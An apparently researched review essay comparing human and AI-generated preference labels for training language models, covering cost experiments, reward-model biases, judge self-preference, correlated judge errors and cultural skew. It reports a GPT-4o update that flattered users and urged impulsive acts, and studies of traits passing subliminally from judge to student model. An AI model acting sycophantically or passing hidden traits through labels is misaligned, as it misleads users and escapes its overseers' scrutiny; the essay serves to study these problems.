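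Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data in ratios from 95/5 to 99/1, and hardly any of the mixtures did as well as the better source alone. Llama's summarization win rate was between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, compared with 59% for human data alone at the same budget. Its best result with synthetic data alone was 72%, from a run that cost at most $1,000. Spending more than $12,000 to add human data to a modest amount of synthetic data therefore made the model considerably worse than using a modest amount of synthetic data alone.

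It would be a mistake to conclude that human and model labels don't mix. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for summaries and found neither a gain nor a significant loss. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, started with GPT-4o's labels and replaced a random 6–7% of them with human ones. The trained model's win rate rose from 49.2% to 52.5% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and from 59.2% to 59.8% on Reddit summaries. (Sending people the pairs that the model probably got wrong worked better than choosing at random.)

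In those two studies, people and models judged responses from the same datasets. Banerjee and colleagues combined datasets whose responses came from different writers, and first trained the model to imitate both sets of responses. Summarizers trained on the mix wrote 37 tokens on average, compared with 92 for models trained on the synthetic data and 213 for models trained on the human data. That the mixed models wrote much shorter summaries than either suggests that the conflict came from differences in how the responses were written and had little to do with the labels.

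### Labels or responses?

The same problem affects the main result. The human and synthetic datasets in this experiment differ in their prompts, responses and labels, so a gap between them can't be attributed to the labels. The responses in the human summarization data date from 2020, when models wrote much worse summaries than the small Tülu model does, so even the preferred summary may be a poor one to imitate, as with the pairs that made Olmo less safe.

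Experiments that swapped only the labels suggest that the responses are the main cause of the 13-point gap between Llama's best synthetic and human results. On the same summarization dataset, Lee and colleagues got a 50–50 result when they compared human and model labels. Two years later, Xu and colleagues relabeled the dataset with GPT-4o and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version. The win rates were 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 59.4% with the original human labels.

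*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training on demonstrations from a stronger model consistently matched or beat reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The feedback also improved models less when they had first been trained on those better demonstrations.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is an extreme case. Its responses are Reddit comments, and a comment counts as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier one on the same post. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, training on this data left all three models below their untrained baselines, even after the researchers kept only four question-and-answer forums and dropped close comparisons. They conclude that the preference signal is probably at fault, since a score reflects jokes and visibility as well as helpfulness. But Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP,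 and once they corrected for length, neither its own labels nor PaLM 2's produced a meaningful improvement. Since better labels didn't help, the comments themselves are at least as much to blame, because they don't read like an assistant's answers.

Small human budgets also did so badly for a simpler reason. Every run began with a base model, and before the model could learn any preference from the data, it had to learn to answer a question and then stop. With 76 examples, seen twice in batches of 16, the model gets about ten updates in each stage of training. Lee et al. and Dubois et al. started with models that had already learned to follow instructions, as a real developer would. A few hundred human labels might be worth much more to such a model than they were here.

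Other limits of the experiment put synthetic data at a disadvantage. An 8-billion-parameter generator is tiny by late-2026 standards, and Banerjee and colleagues think its quality limited their synthetic results more than the budget did. A stronger generator might produce better results, or match these at a different price. The helpfulness curves for human data were still rising at $13,000, so nobody knows where they would have leveled off.

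In one swapped-label experiment, human labels did better than model labels after they were cleaned. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Xu and colleagues measured a win rate of 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 51.0% with the original human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. They then trained a reward model on the human labels and flipped the quarter of the labels that conflicted with its scores. This raised the win rate to 55.7% without any new human input.

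One would expect this result if many of the human errors were random. In a related test, the researchers ran five rounds of relabeling on GPT-4o mini's labels without human help. Accuracy, measured against the cleaned human labels, stayed at about 75%, so that model's errors were probably more systematic. The raw human labels therefore contained more useful information than their first result suggested, and comparisons that use them without cleaning probably underestimate their value.

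### When a model picks the winner

Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded those last results, and gpt-oss-20b graded all of Banerjee and colleagues'. Using a model to grade a test of whether model judgment can replace human judgment is circular, because it assumes part of the answer. An assistant trained on model labels could win because it is better, or because it has learned to produce what model graders score highly.

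Banerjee and colleagues did check their grader against people. Two of the researchers each judged the same 50 comparisons per task:

| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The grader and one person | 72% | 78% |
| The grader and the other person | 76% | 66% |

The grader agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. But with 50 comparisons, each agreement rate has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. On summarization, the two people agreed 60% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance, so their judgments provide little standard for assessing the grader. Both people also co-wrote the paper and may not have the same taste as users.

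Even a precise agreement rate wouldn't show how much a grader's win rates differ from a person's. If the two disagree on 25% of comparisons, their win rates for a model can differ by anything from 0 to 25 points, depending on whether the disagreements cancel out or mostly favor one side. Measuring the difference would require comparing the two win rates separately for models trained on human data and models trained on synthetic data, and 50 comparisons spread over many models are far too few for that.

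Disagreements between model and human labels can be quite one-sided. In experiments by Dubois and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answers to Davinci003's 70% of the time, while simulated labelers built from OpenAI models preferred them 79% of the time. For Davinci001, an older model, the figures were 33% and 24%. The simulated labelers' ranking of all the systems tested correlated almost perfectly with the human ranking, but they widened the gap between GPT-4 and Davinci001 from 37 points to 55. This suggests trusting model graders to identify the better of two very different systems, but being wary of using them to judge a gap of 5 or 10 points or to estimate how much money it would take to close a gap.

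Graders can also favor models trained on their own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The same three models then graded these students against one another. For each pair of graders, they measured how far a grader's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two graders' win rates for that student, as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o gave its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gave the same student 38%, the average would be 50% and the excess would be 12 points, or 24% of the average.

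The excess was about that large when GPT-4o and Gemini graded each other's students, at 24% and 28% for the two student models. It was 16% and 22% for the Llama and Gemini pair, but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero result doesn't rule out bias, because the score only measures differences between two graders and would also be zero if GPT-4o and Llama shared the same bias.

Banerjee and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem by using a generator, labeler and grader from three different developers. Their second grader agreed with the first on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summarization comparisons. But this grader was a newer Qwen model, from the same family as the labeler, so it isn't a fully independent check.

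The labeler and grader prompts were less independent than the models themselves. For summaries, both prompts had the same opening question, nearly the same definitions of coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the same instruction not to give too much weight to polished sentences. DPO on the synthetic pairs therefore trained the models toward standards very close to the grader's, whereas the people who labeled the human data had never seen that prompt. The grader was also instructed to fail any summary that repeated itself or was longer than the post. Untrained models ramble, so the early gains from synthetic data may largely reflect the models learning to end their summaries sooner.

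A preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the result, because the models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers. On helpfulness, they averaged 82 tokens, compared with 288 for the models trained on HelpSteer3.

The two comparisons that people graded are more trustworthy on this point, although Lee and colleagues used a language model to help choose which version of each assistant the raters would see. Both comparisons date from 2023, rely on model judges far weaker than current ones, and cover only chat and summaries. Lambert notes that no study has focused on the balance between human and model feedback across broader domains, which would include reasoning.

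Human grading would be cheap by the standards of these experiments. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to judge 805 comparisons. At that rate, it would cost about $3,700 to compare the best human-data model with the best synthetic-data model on all 2,048 test prompts for all three base models and both tasks. That is less than a third of the assumed price of one of the large human datasets.

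## Which errors do model labels carry, and why does more data not remove them?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy and model labels are biased. Buying more labels reduces the noise but not the bias.

If each human rater picks the better response 70% of the time and the raters' mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, a majority of seven 87%, and a majority of nine 90%. A large enough group would almost never be wrong. A judge model that is right on 85% of pairs and always errs on the same 15% beats a single rater and roughly equals a panel of five, but asking it repeatedly does not make it more accurate.

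Developers rarely pay for nine labels per pair, though. They usually buy one label for each of many pairs, and the reward model averages over them because it has to fit thousands of similar comparisons at once. If the judge's 15% of wrong labels have nothing in common, the reward model can't learn a rule from them, and they average out much as noise does, even though the judge would repeat them if asked again. Only errors that follow a pattern remain, and with more pairs the reward model learns that pattern more precisely.

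People's mistakes aren't independent either. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where a flattering response tempts all of them. Each rater is right 70% of the time overall. But a majority vote of nine raters is right on only 80% of pairs, and the figure falls toward 75% in very large groups, because they almost always choose the flattering response on those pairs. Even unlimited human labels would then be less accurate than the judge at 85%. So the rule of thumb holds only if people's shared biases are small compared with the judge's.

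### Length, jargon and flattery

Some of the patterned errors in model labels look like exaggerated human tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much models favor length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that the two rewrites differed mainly in that feature. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority judgment with the choices of four open reward models and three general-purpose judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

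The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, they did worse than chance. Lists were the exception, with disagreement on only about 15% of pairs, because the models chose the list 89.5% of the time and people liked lists too.

The general-purpose judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it about as often as people did. A developer who uses a general-purpose judge to label pairs therefore risks adding a preference for flattery to the labels that the human raters in this study didn't have.

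To find out where the reward models had picked up their tastes, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs the models had trained on. When only one response used a list, the labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. (The researchers treat these as human choices, but the collection combines several datasets made in different ways.)

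In the controlled pairs, people slightly disfavored responses with the five features (average correlation with winning −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favored them (+0.36). This may be because good answers to technical questions often contain technical words. When labelers prefer such an answer for its content, the reward model still learns to score the words highly.

### How a small lean becomes a habit

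Arithmetic partly explains how labels favoring jargon by 54 to 46 can produce a model that strongly favors it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these labels exactly scores the jargon version higher by log(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18, which at this stage accurately reflects the weak preference in the labels.

If two responses are otherwise equal and a developer keeps whichever scores higher, the developer will always keep the one with jargon. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty has a weaker effect, but it still multiplies the odds of the jargon version by exp(0.18 / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. An assistant that used jargon half the time would end up using it about 85% of the time if β were 0.1, and 97% if it were 0.05. Collecting ten times as many labels would measure the 0.18 advantage more precisely but would not reduce it.

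Training data that targets a specific bias can reduce it even when more data of the same kind doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting that response. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favored flattering responses slightly less often than people did, and the extra examples widened that gap. The method therefore requires someone to have identified the bias and measured what people want, and it can still overshoot.

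### When users rewarded flattery

Human feedback can produce the same problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

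The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal. OpenAI had said earlier that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

The clicks probably recorded quite accurately what users liked at the time. They were biased only as a measure of what would be good for those users over weeks of conversation, and more clicks would have had the same bias. So whether human feedback is "low-bias" depends on what the developer wants it to measure. Paid labelers who compare two responses under written instructions may be less prone to this error, but they too judge a response soon after reading it and don't live with its consequences.

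OpenAI's checks before the release show how easily measures that share a bias can seem to confirm each other. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, reports that automated tests missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". The company released it anyway, after A/B tests in which users responded well. But those tests also measured users' immediate reactions, so they couldn't show that such reactions were a poor guide. The testers' impression was better evidence because it came from a different kind of judgment.

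### Judges that favor their relatives

Model judges' preference for long or flattering answers has a rough counterpart in human raters, but other errors depend on which model is judging. The best known is self-preference, which Lambert describes as models preferring their own responses to those of other models.

Having a different model do the judging doesn't fully solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to 8,707 hard exam questions were correct. The judge Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

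Goel and colleagues found that, across 39 models, judges accepted more answers from models whose answers resembled their own. They measured resemblance by how often two models gave the same answer, including the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Better models also tend to resemble good judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between resemblance and acceptance was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge.

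This suggests that much of the favoritism is shared error. If a judge and a writer have both learned, wrongly, that airlines must restore miles within a day of booking, the judge will approve an answer that tells the user to wait for the refund. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they graded models against a judge's own answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

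When a model labels its own responses, the overlap in errors is greatest, so the labels are least informative where the model is confidently mistaken. Goel and colleagues found related evidence when they trained larger models on smaller models' labels. Across 12 pairs, the larger model gained more on tasks where its answers differed more from the smaller model's.

Favoritism can also pass through training data. GPT-4o and Gemini, acting as judges, each overrated the student model trained on its own answers. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage, and they also measured it when the judge was only related to the model that wrote the answers. The table uses their measure of excess win rate.

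| Relation between judge and writer of the training answers | Excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In all of these cases, the students had trained on written answers. When they trained with DPO on labels alone, for responses that other models had written, the excess averaged only 5.2% across two benchmarks (7.7% and 2.7%). That is reassuring about labels, but it comes from one small student model and one pair of judges. Many developers also have a single model write the responses and label them, which would allow leakage through both the responses and the labels.

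The judges seem to favor their own students' responses without recognizing them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those responses, they did about as well as guessing, though a small trained classifier could tell which of three students had written a response 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their distinctive style cut the excess preference for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the bias comes from style. The bias was weakest on mathematics and stronger on subjective questions, where developers most need a judge.

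### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a student model on those numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes chose the cat.

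There the teacher wrote the training data, whereas a judge only chooses between responses. Each label carries a single bit of information, so the judge has far less room to pass anything on. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether one bit per label is enough. They had a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B model write five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the model judged them, once after being told that it loved, for example, cats, and once with a neutral prompt. For each sequence, the researchers labeled as preferred the continuation whose probability rose most from the neutral prompt to the cat prompt, and as rejected the one whose probability rose least.

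Training the neutral model on these pairs made it more likely than a control model to name the target animal, and training it on the same pairs with the labels reversed made it less likely. In some cases, a second round strengthened the effect. But the effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas. Comparing the two prompts also isolates the judge's trait from everything else that affects its preferences, which ordinary labeling would not do.

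Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a more realistic process. A small student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, a judge scored them, and reinforcement learning trained the student to score higher. The judge was the same model as the student, but prompted or further trained to favor one animal. To separate the effect of this preference from the other effects of training, they compared each student with an otherwise identical one whose judge favored a different animal.

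Transfer from judge to student was established in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, each time in the direction of the judge's preference. The transfer was small. In one version, the relative likelihood of the names "jerboa" and "badger" shifted by about 7%, and the student's answers didn't change. But when the procedure was repeated with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies did appear in the students' answers.

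They also found that judges favored invented words that shared letters with the name of the animal in their prompt. When the judges scored numbers, they slightly preferred larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size. Most of these preferences remained when the prompt said "You hate" the animal instead of "You love" it, so the scores mainly reflected whether the animal's name appeared in the prompt.

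Researchers disagree about how closely related the two models must be:

- Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions. Training on the answers raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to 60%, but did nothing for a student with a different one.
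- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small base models even when they differed in starting weights, corpus, size or architecture. In some models, how often each number appeared carried much of the signal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, but the pre-training experiments found that the effect doesn't require LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives what seems the fairest summary: transfer is strongest between models with the same base, and there is decent evidence of weaker transfer between others. Using a judge from a different model family than the student is therefore a sensible precaution, though in self-labeling methods the two share a base by design.

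These results are consistent with the claim that human writing influences model labels. A judge's association between jerboas and certain numbers presumably comes from its corpus too, like the different values that reward models inherit from Llama and Gemma. But nobody who wrote about jerboas was expressing an opinion about numbers, so a label that depends on this association doesn't extend anyone's judgment. The same is true of a label that depends on whether the judge is related to the model that wrote the response. These effects probably have little influence on labels for ordinary responses, which have plenty of real content to judge, and the measured effects of labels alone are modest. They matter most when two responses are nearly equal, and are hard to find by reading the data.

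### Nine judges, about two votes

Judges from different companies make many of the same errors, which limits how much a majority vote among them can help. If their errors were independent, the arithmetic for human raters would apply and a panel of nine would be far better than any one judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation φ into the number of independent votes that k judges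 are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the measurement on three other datasets. RewardBench, which consists of preference pairs with known answers, is the closest of the three to labeling training data. The last column of the table shows results for simulated judges that have the same error rates but vote independently.

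| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preference pairs (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the best judge alone would have done better than the judges' combined votes, though identifying that judge requires some correct answers. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it looks. On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas judges who erred independently would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

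When the judges reasoned before answering, the correlation rose slightly to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell slightly to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference on the same dataset. Pairs of judges from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than other pairs, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

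By the same formula, Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That implies an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.17, lower than the 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same datasets. The comparison favors people because the human majority defined the right answer. If most people share a mistake, this method counts it as correct and marks the models wrong for avoiding it. Some sentence pairs are also ambiguous enough that the minority answer is reasonable. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

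Other studies found the same overlap on questions that have factual answers. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same option, so that option could win the vote.

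Better models may not solve the problem of shared mistakes. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and Kim et al. found this even after accounting for company and architecture. A more accurate judge is still usually worth using because it makes fewer mistakes in total. But as judges improve, adding a second one of the same quality helps less, and more of the remaining mistakes are ones that no other model would catch. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation between judges' errors, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. It is still unknown whether specialized training, different architectures or panels that include people could lower the correlation that much.

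## Whose preferences are missing from the written record?

Adding more judges can't supply a preference that is missing from the text they all learned from. The preferences in a corpus can differ from those of a population because some people don't write, those who do leave things out, and what people write isn't always what they would choose.

### From a population to a corpus

Many people write little or nothing that a developer could collect. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet and that some cultures rely more on speech than on writing. In a village where elders settle debts between neighbors by talking them through, people may have firm views about what a borrower owes that no web page records. A judge model that labels the case of the airline miles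 has to rely on the norms of people who post online.

People who do write still leave most of life out. Someone who ends a friendship over 40,000 lost miles may start a long forum thread, but a friend who shrugs off the loss has nothing to post. People also write about each other, and outsiders' descriptions can outweigh what a group would say about itself. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares advice from three models with answers to the World Values Survey, which covers people in many countries. Japanese respondents scored as more individualist than Germans, at 4.07 against 3.38. Yet all three models treated Japan as more collectivist than its respondents' answers suggest, by 0.43 points on average, and Germany as more individualist. Old stereotypes of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded would explain this, since so many people have written them down.

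What people write can also differ from what they choose. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity in a language model. The same people then talked to models and rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice of a response. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, which Kirk and colleagues note may be partly due to the task's design.

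Some preferences leave no written trace. Suppose the friend earned those miles on flights to visit her dying mother, is glad to be rid of them, and would hate to be offered money for them, but has told nobody. A model trained on everything ever written would still predict that she wants the offer, because most people in her position would. But if she saw one message offering to pay and another that only apologized, she could pick the apology without explaining why. A paid labeler wouldn't know her reasons either, so this example supports asking the people concerned rather than using human labels in general.

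### Which groups do models resemble?

Early evidence came from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, overall and in 60 demographic groups. Their score for the match runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far apart the answers are. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option down scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

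OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 for how closely its answers matched those of people earning under $30,000, and 0.777 for people earning over $100,000. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, the order reversed, with scores of 0.692 and 0.708. The gap between income groups is small in both models. The drop from davinci to text-davinci-003 is larger, especially for the poorer group. The feedback-trained model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas people in any group disagree with each other.

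OpenAI's feedback-trained models gave answers closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Santurkar and colleagues note that this group resembles the labelers OpenAI described for InstructGPT. Many of those labelers were young and had degrees, and hardly any were over 65. The researchers couldn't show that the labelers caused the shift, and a feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to the base models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human labels will correct a skewed corpus.

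Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, asked a similar question about a model trained with a constitution. He gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree about them, and compared its answers with national averages from 90 countries. Its answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked fourteenth and Libya last (0.28).

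Pourdavood's most striking claim is that Claude's answers to 31 of 47 questions lay outside the range of national averages. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. But this compares one respondent with averages, and plenty of individual people would also answer 10. When asked whether they would object to drug addicts as neighbors, people can only answer 1 or 2, and national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so every individual answer falls outside the range. The result does show that Claude's answers sit consistently at one end, but not that Claude holds views no human group holds.

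The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants one judge to serve many countries. Pourdavood rewrote each question as a request for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay, and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Naming a country changed the position behind the advice in only a quarter of the comparisons, and 60% of those changes were toward the country's own views. The average shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Claude itself coded the advice, but a human coder who checked 40 responses nearly always agreed. A fuller description of local norms might have had more effect than a single sentence.

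Pourdavood suspects that the constitution is the cause. A principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" sets no limit, so a judge that applies it keeps favoring whichever response goes further. This could well happen, but the study did not test any model trained another way. It also concerns an older constitution, which Anthropic has since rewritten for its current models, as *Living constitutions* (2026) describes.

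The lean probably doesn't require a constitution. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models from many developers on everyday requests and found the same lean in all of them. They also surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. One scale for these values ran from traditional and religious to secular, and another from concern with security to self-expression.

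In every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales. The models' answers in English clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner, and only 41% of people's scores were as far into that corner as the lowest model scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. That fits the idea that training text affects the answers, because the models presumably learned Hindi from different writers.

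### Can a survey measure a model's values?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give good reasons to doubt many of these measurements. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models and changed only the presentation, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who listed the answers in the other order could therefore have matched a model to a different culture.

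Their best example concerns GPT-4o, which earlier researchers had found to value lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced such a ranking when the model had to favor one country, but when they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time. This matters for preference data because the Constitutional AI judge also had to pick (A) or (B). A judge with no real preference still produces labels, and those labels may follow a pattern that nobody intended.

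Pourdavood's results look steadier than this. Claude gave the same answer five times out of five on 40 questions, and removing the instructions that introduced the survey barely changed its answers, though Claude refused far more often. But repeating a question in the same format doesn't test what Khan and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues' findings are the hardest to dismiss because they come from ordinary open-ended answers, which have no list of options to reorder. Current models do seem to lean secular and individualist in English, but these studies don't reliably show which country a model most resembles.

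This instability does not support using model labels, either. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers differed from people's answers, on average, 6.1 times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. A prompt tuned on real survey answers reduced the ratio to 1.9, so people from another country were still a closer match, on average, than the model.

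### When a model plays a member of a group

A developer who knows that a judge leans one way might ask it to judge as someone else would. Wang and colleagues tested how well models play such roles, using 3,200 participants and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and other people answered while imagining that they belonged to the group. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group, and the researchers used six measures to see which set of human answers the models' answers resembled.

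For some groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations more than the group's own answers. When models answered as a person with impaired vision about what life in America is like, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. On immigration, GPT-4 in that role mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely writers state their own identity. People with poor eyesight, for example, usually don't mention it when they write about immigration, so pages that mention it are often written about them by other people.

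The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than people did. When asked about being non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that they use both "he" and "they". Across a hundred answers to a question, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the sampling temperature turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's.

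One result favors model labels. Wang and colleagues didn't find that models sounded like outsiders when the task was to say whether a message was toxic, and people's identities made little difference to how they answered. That task is much closer to labeling a preference pair than describing one's life is. A model judge may therefore do well enough on constrained questions where groups mostly agree, and do worst where the developer has the most reason to ask for a particular group's view.

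Those models date from 2023, but the problem persists in newer ones. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six recent models play 640 Korean citizens, each with an age, sex, education, region and life story. The personas answered eight policy questions from national surveys. In the main tests, which used GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing each position differed from the real share in the same demographic group by an average of 29 percentage points. On one question about work and family, all the personas chose the same position, while real Koreans split 61 to 39.

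The personas also got the differences between groups wrong. When one group of Koreans favored a position more than another did, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same age, sex, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. If a developer had used these personas to label data "as older Koreans would", the labels would have been consistent but often wrong.

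### Datasets that ask more people

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that human preference data often comes from crowdworkers, tech workers and students, mostly in rich Western countries. The paper found only one step toward a constitution written with public participation, and it included only people in the United States. Studies that compare model labels with "human" labels are therefore usually comparing them with labels from a small and unusual group of people.

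Two datasets were built to widen that group. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models about subjects the participants chose, and encouraged them to discuss their values and issues that divide their communities. Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues, covers fewer countries but has far more data. The table, which uses counts by Zhang and colleagues, compares both with Anthropic's dialogue data, the source of many human labels in earlier experiments.

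| | Anthropic's dialogue data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written reasons | no | for whole conversations | for 44% of comparisons |

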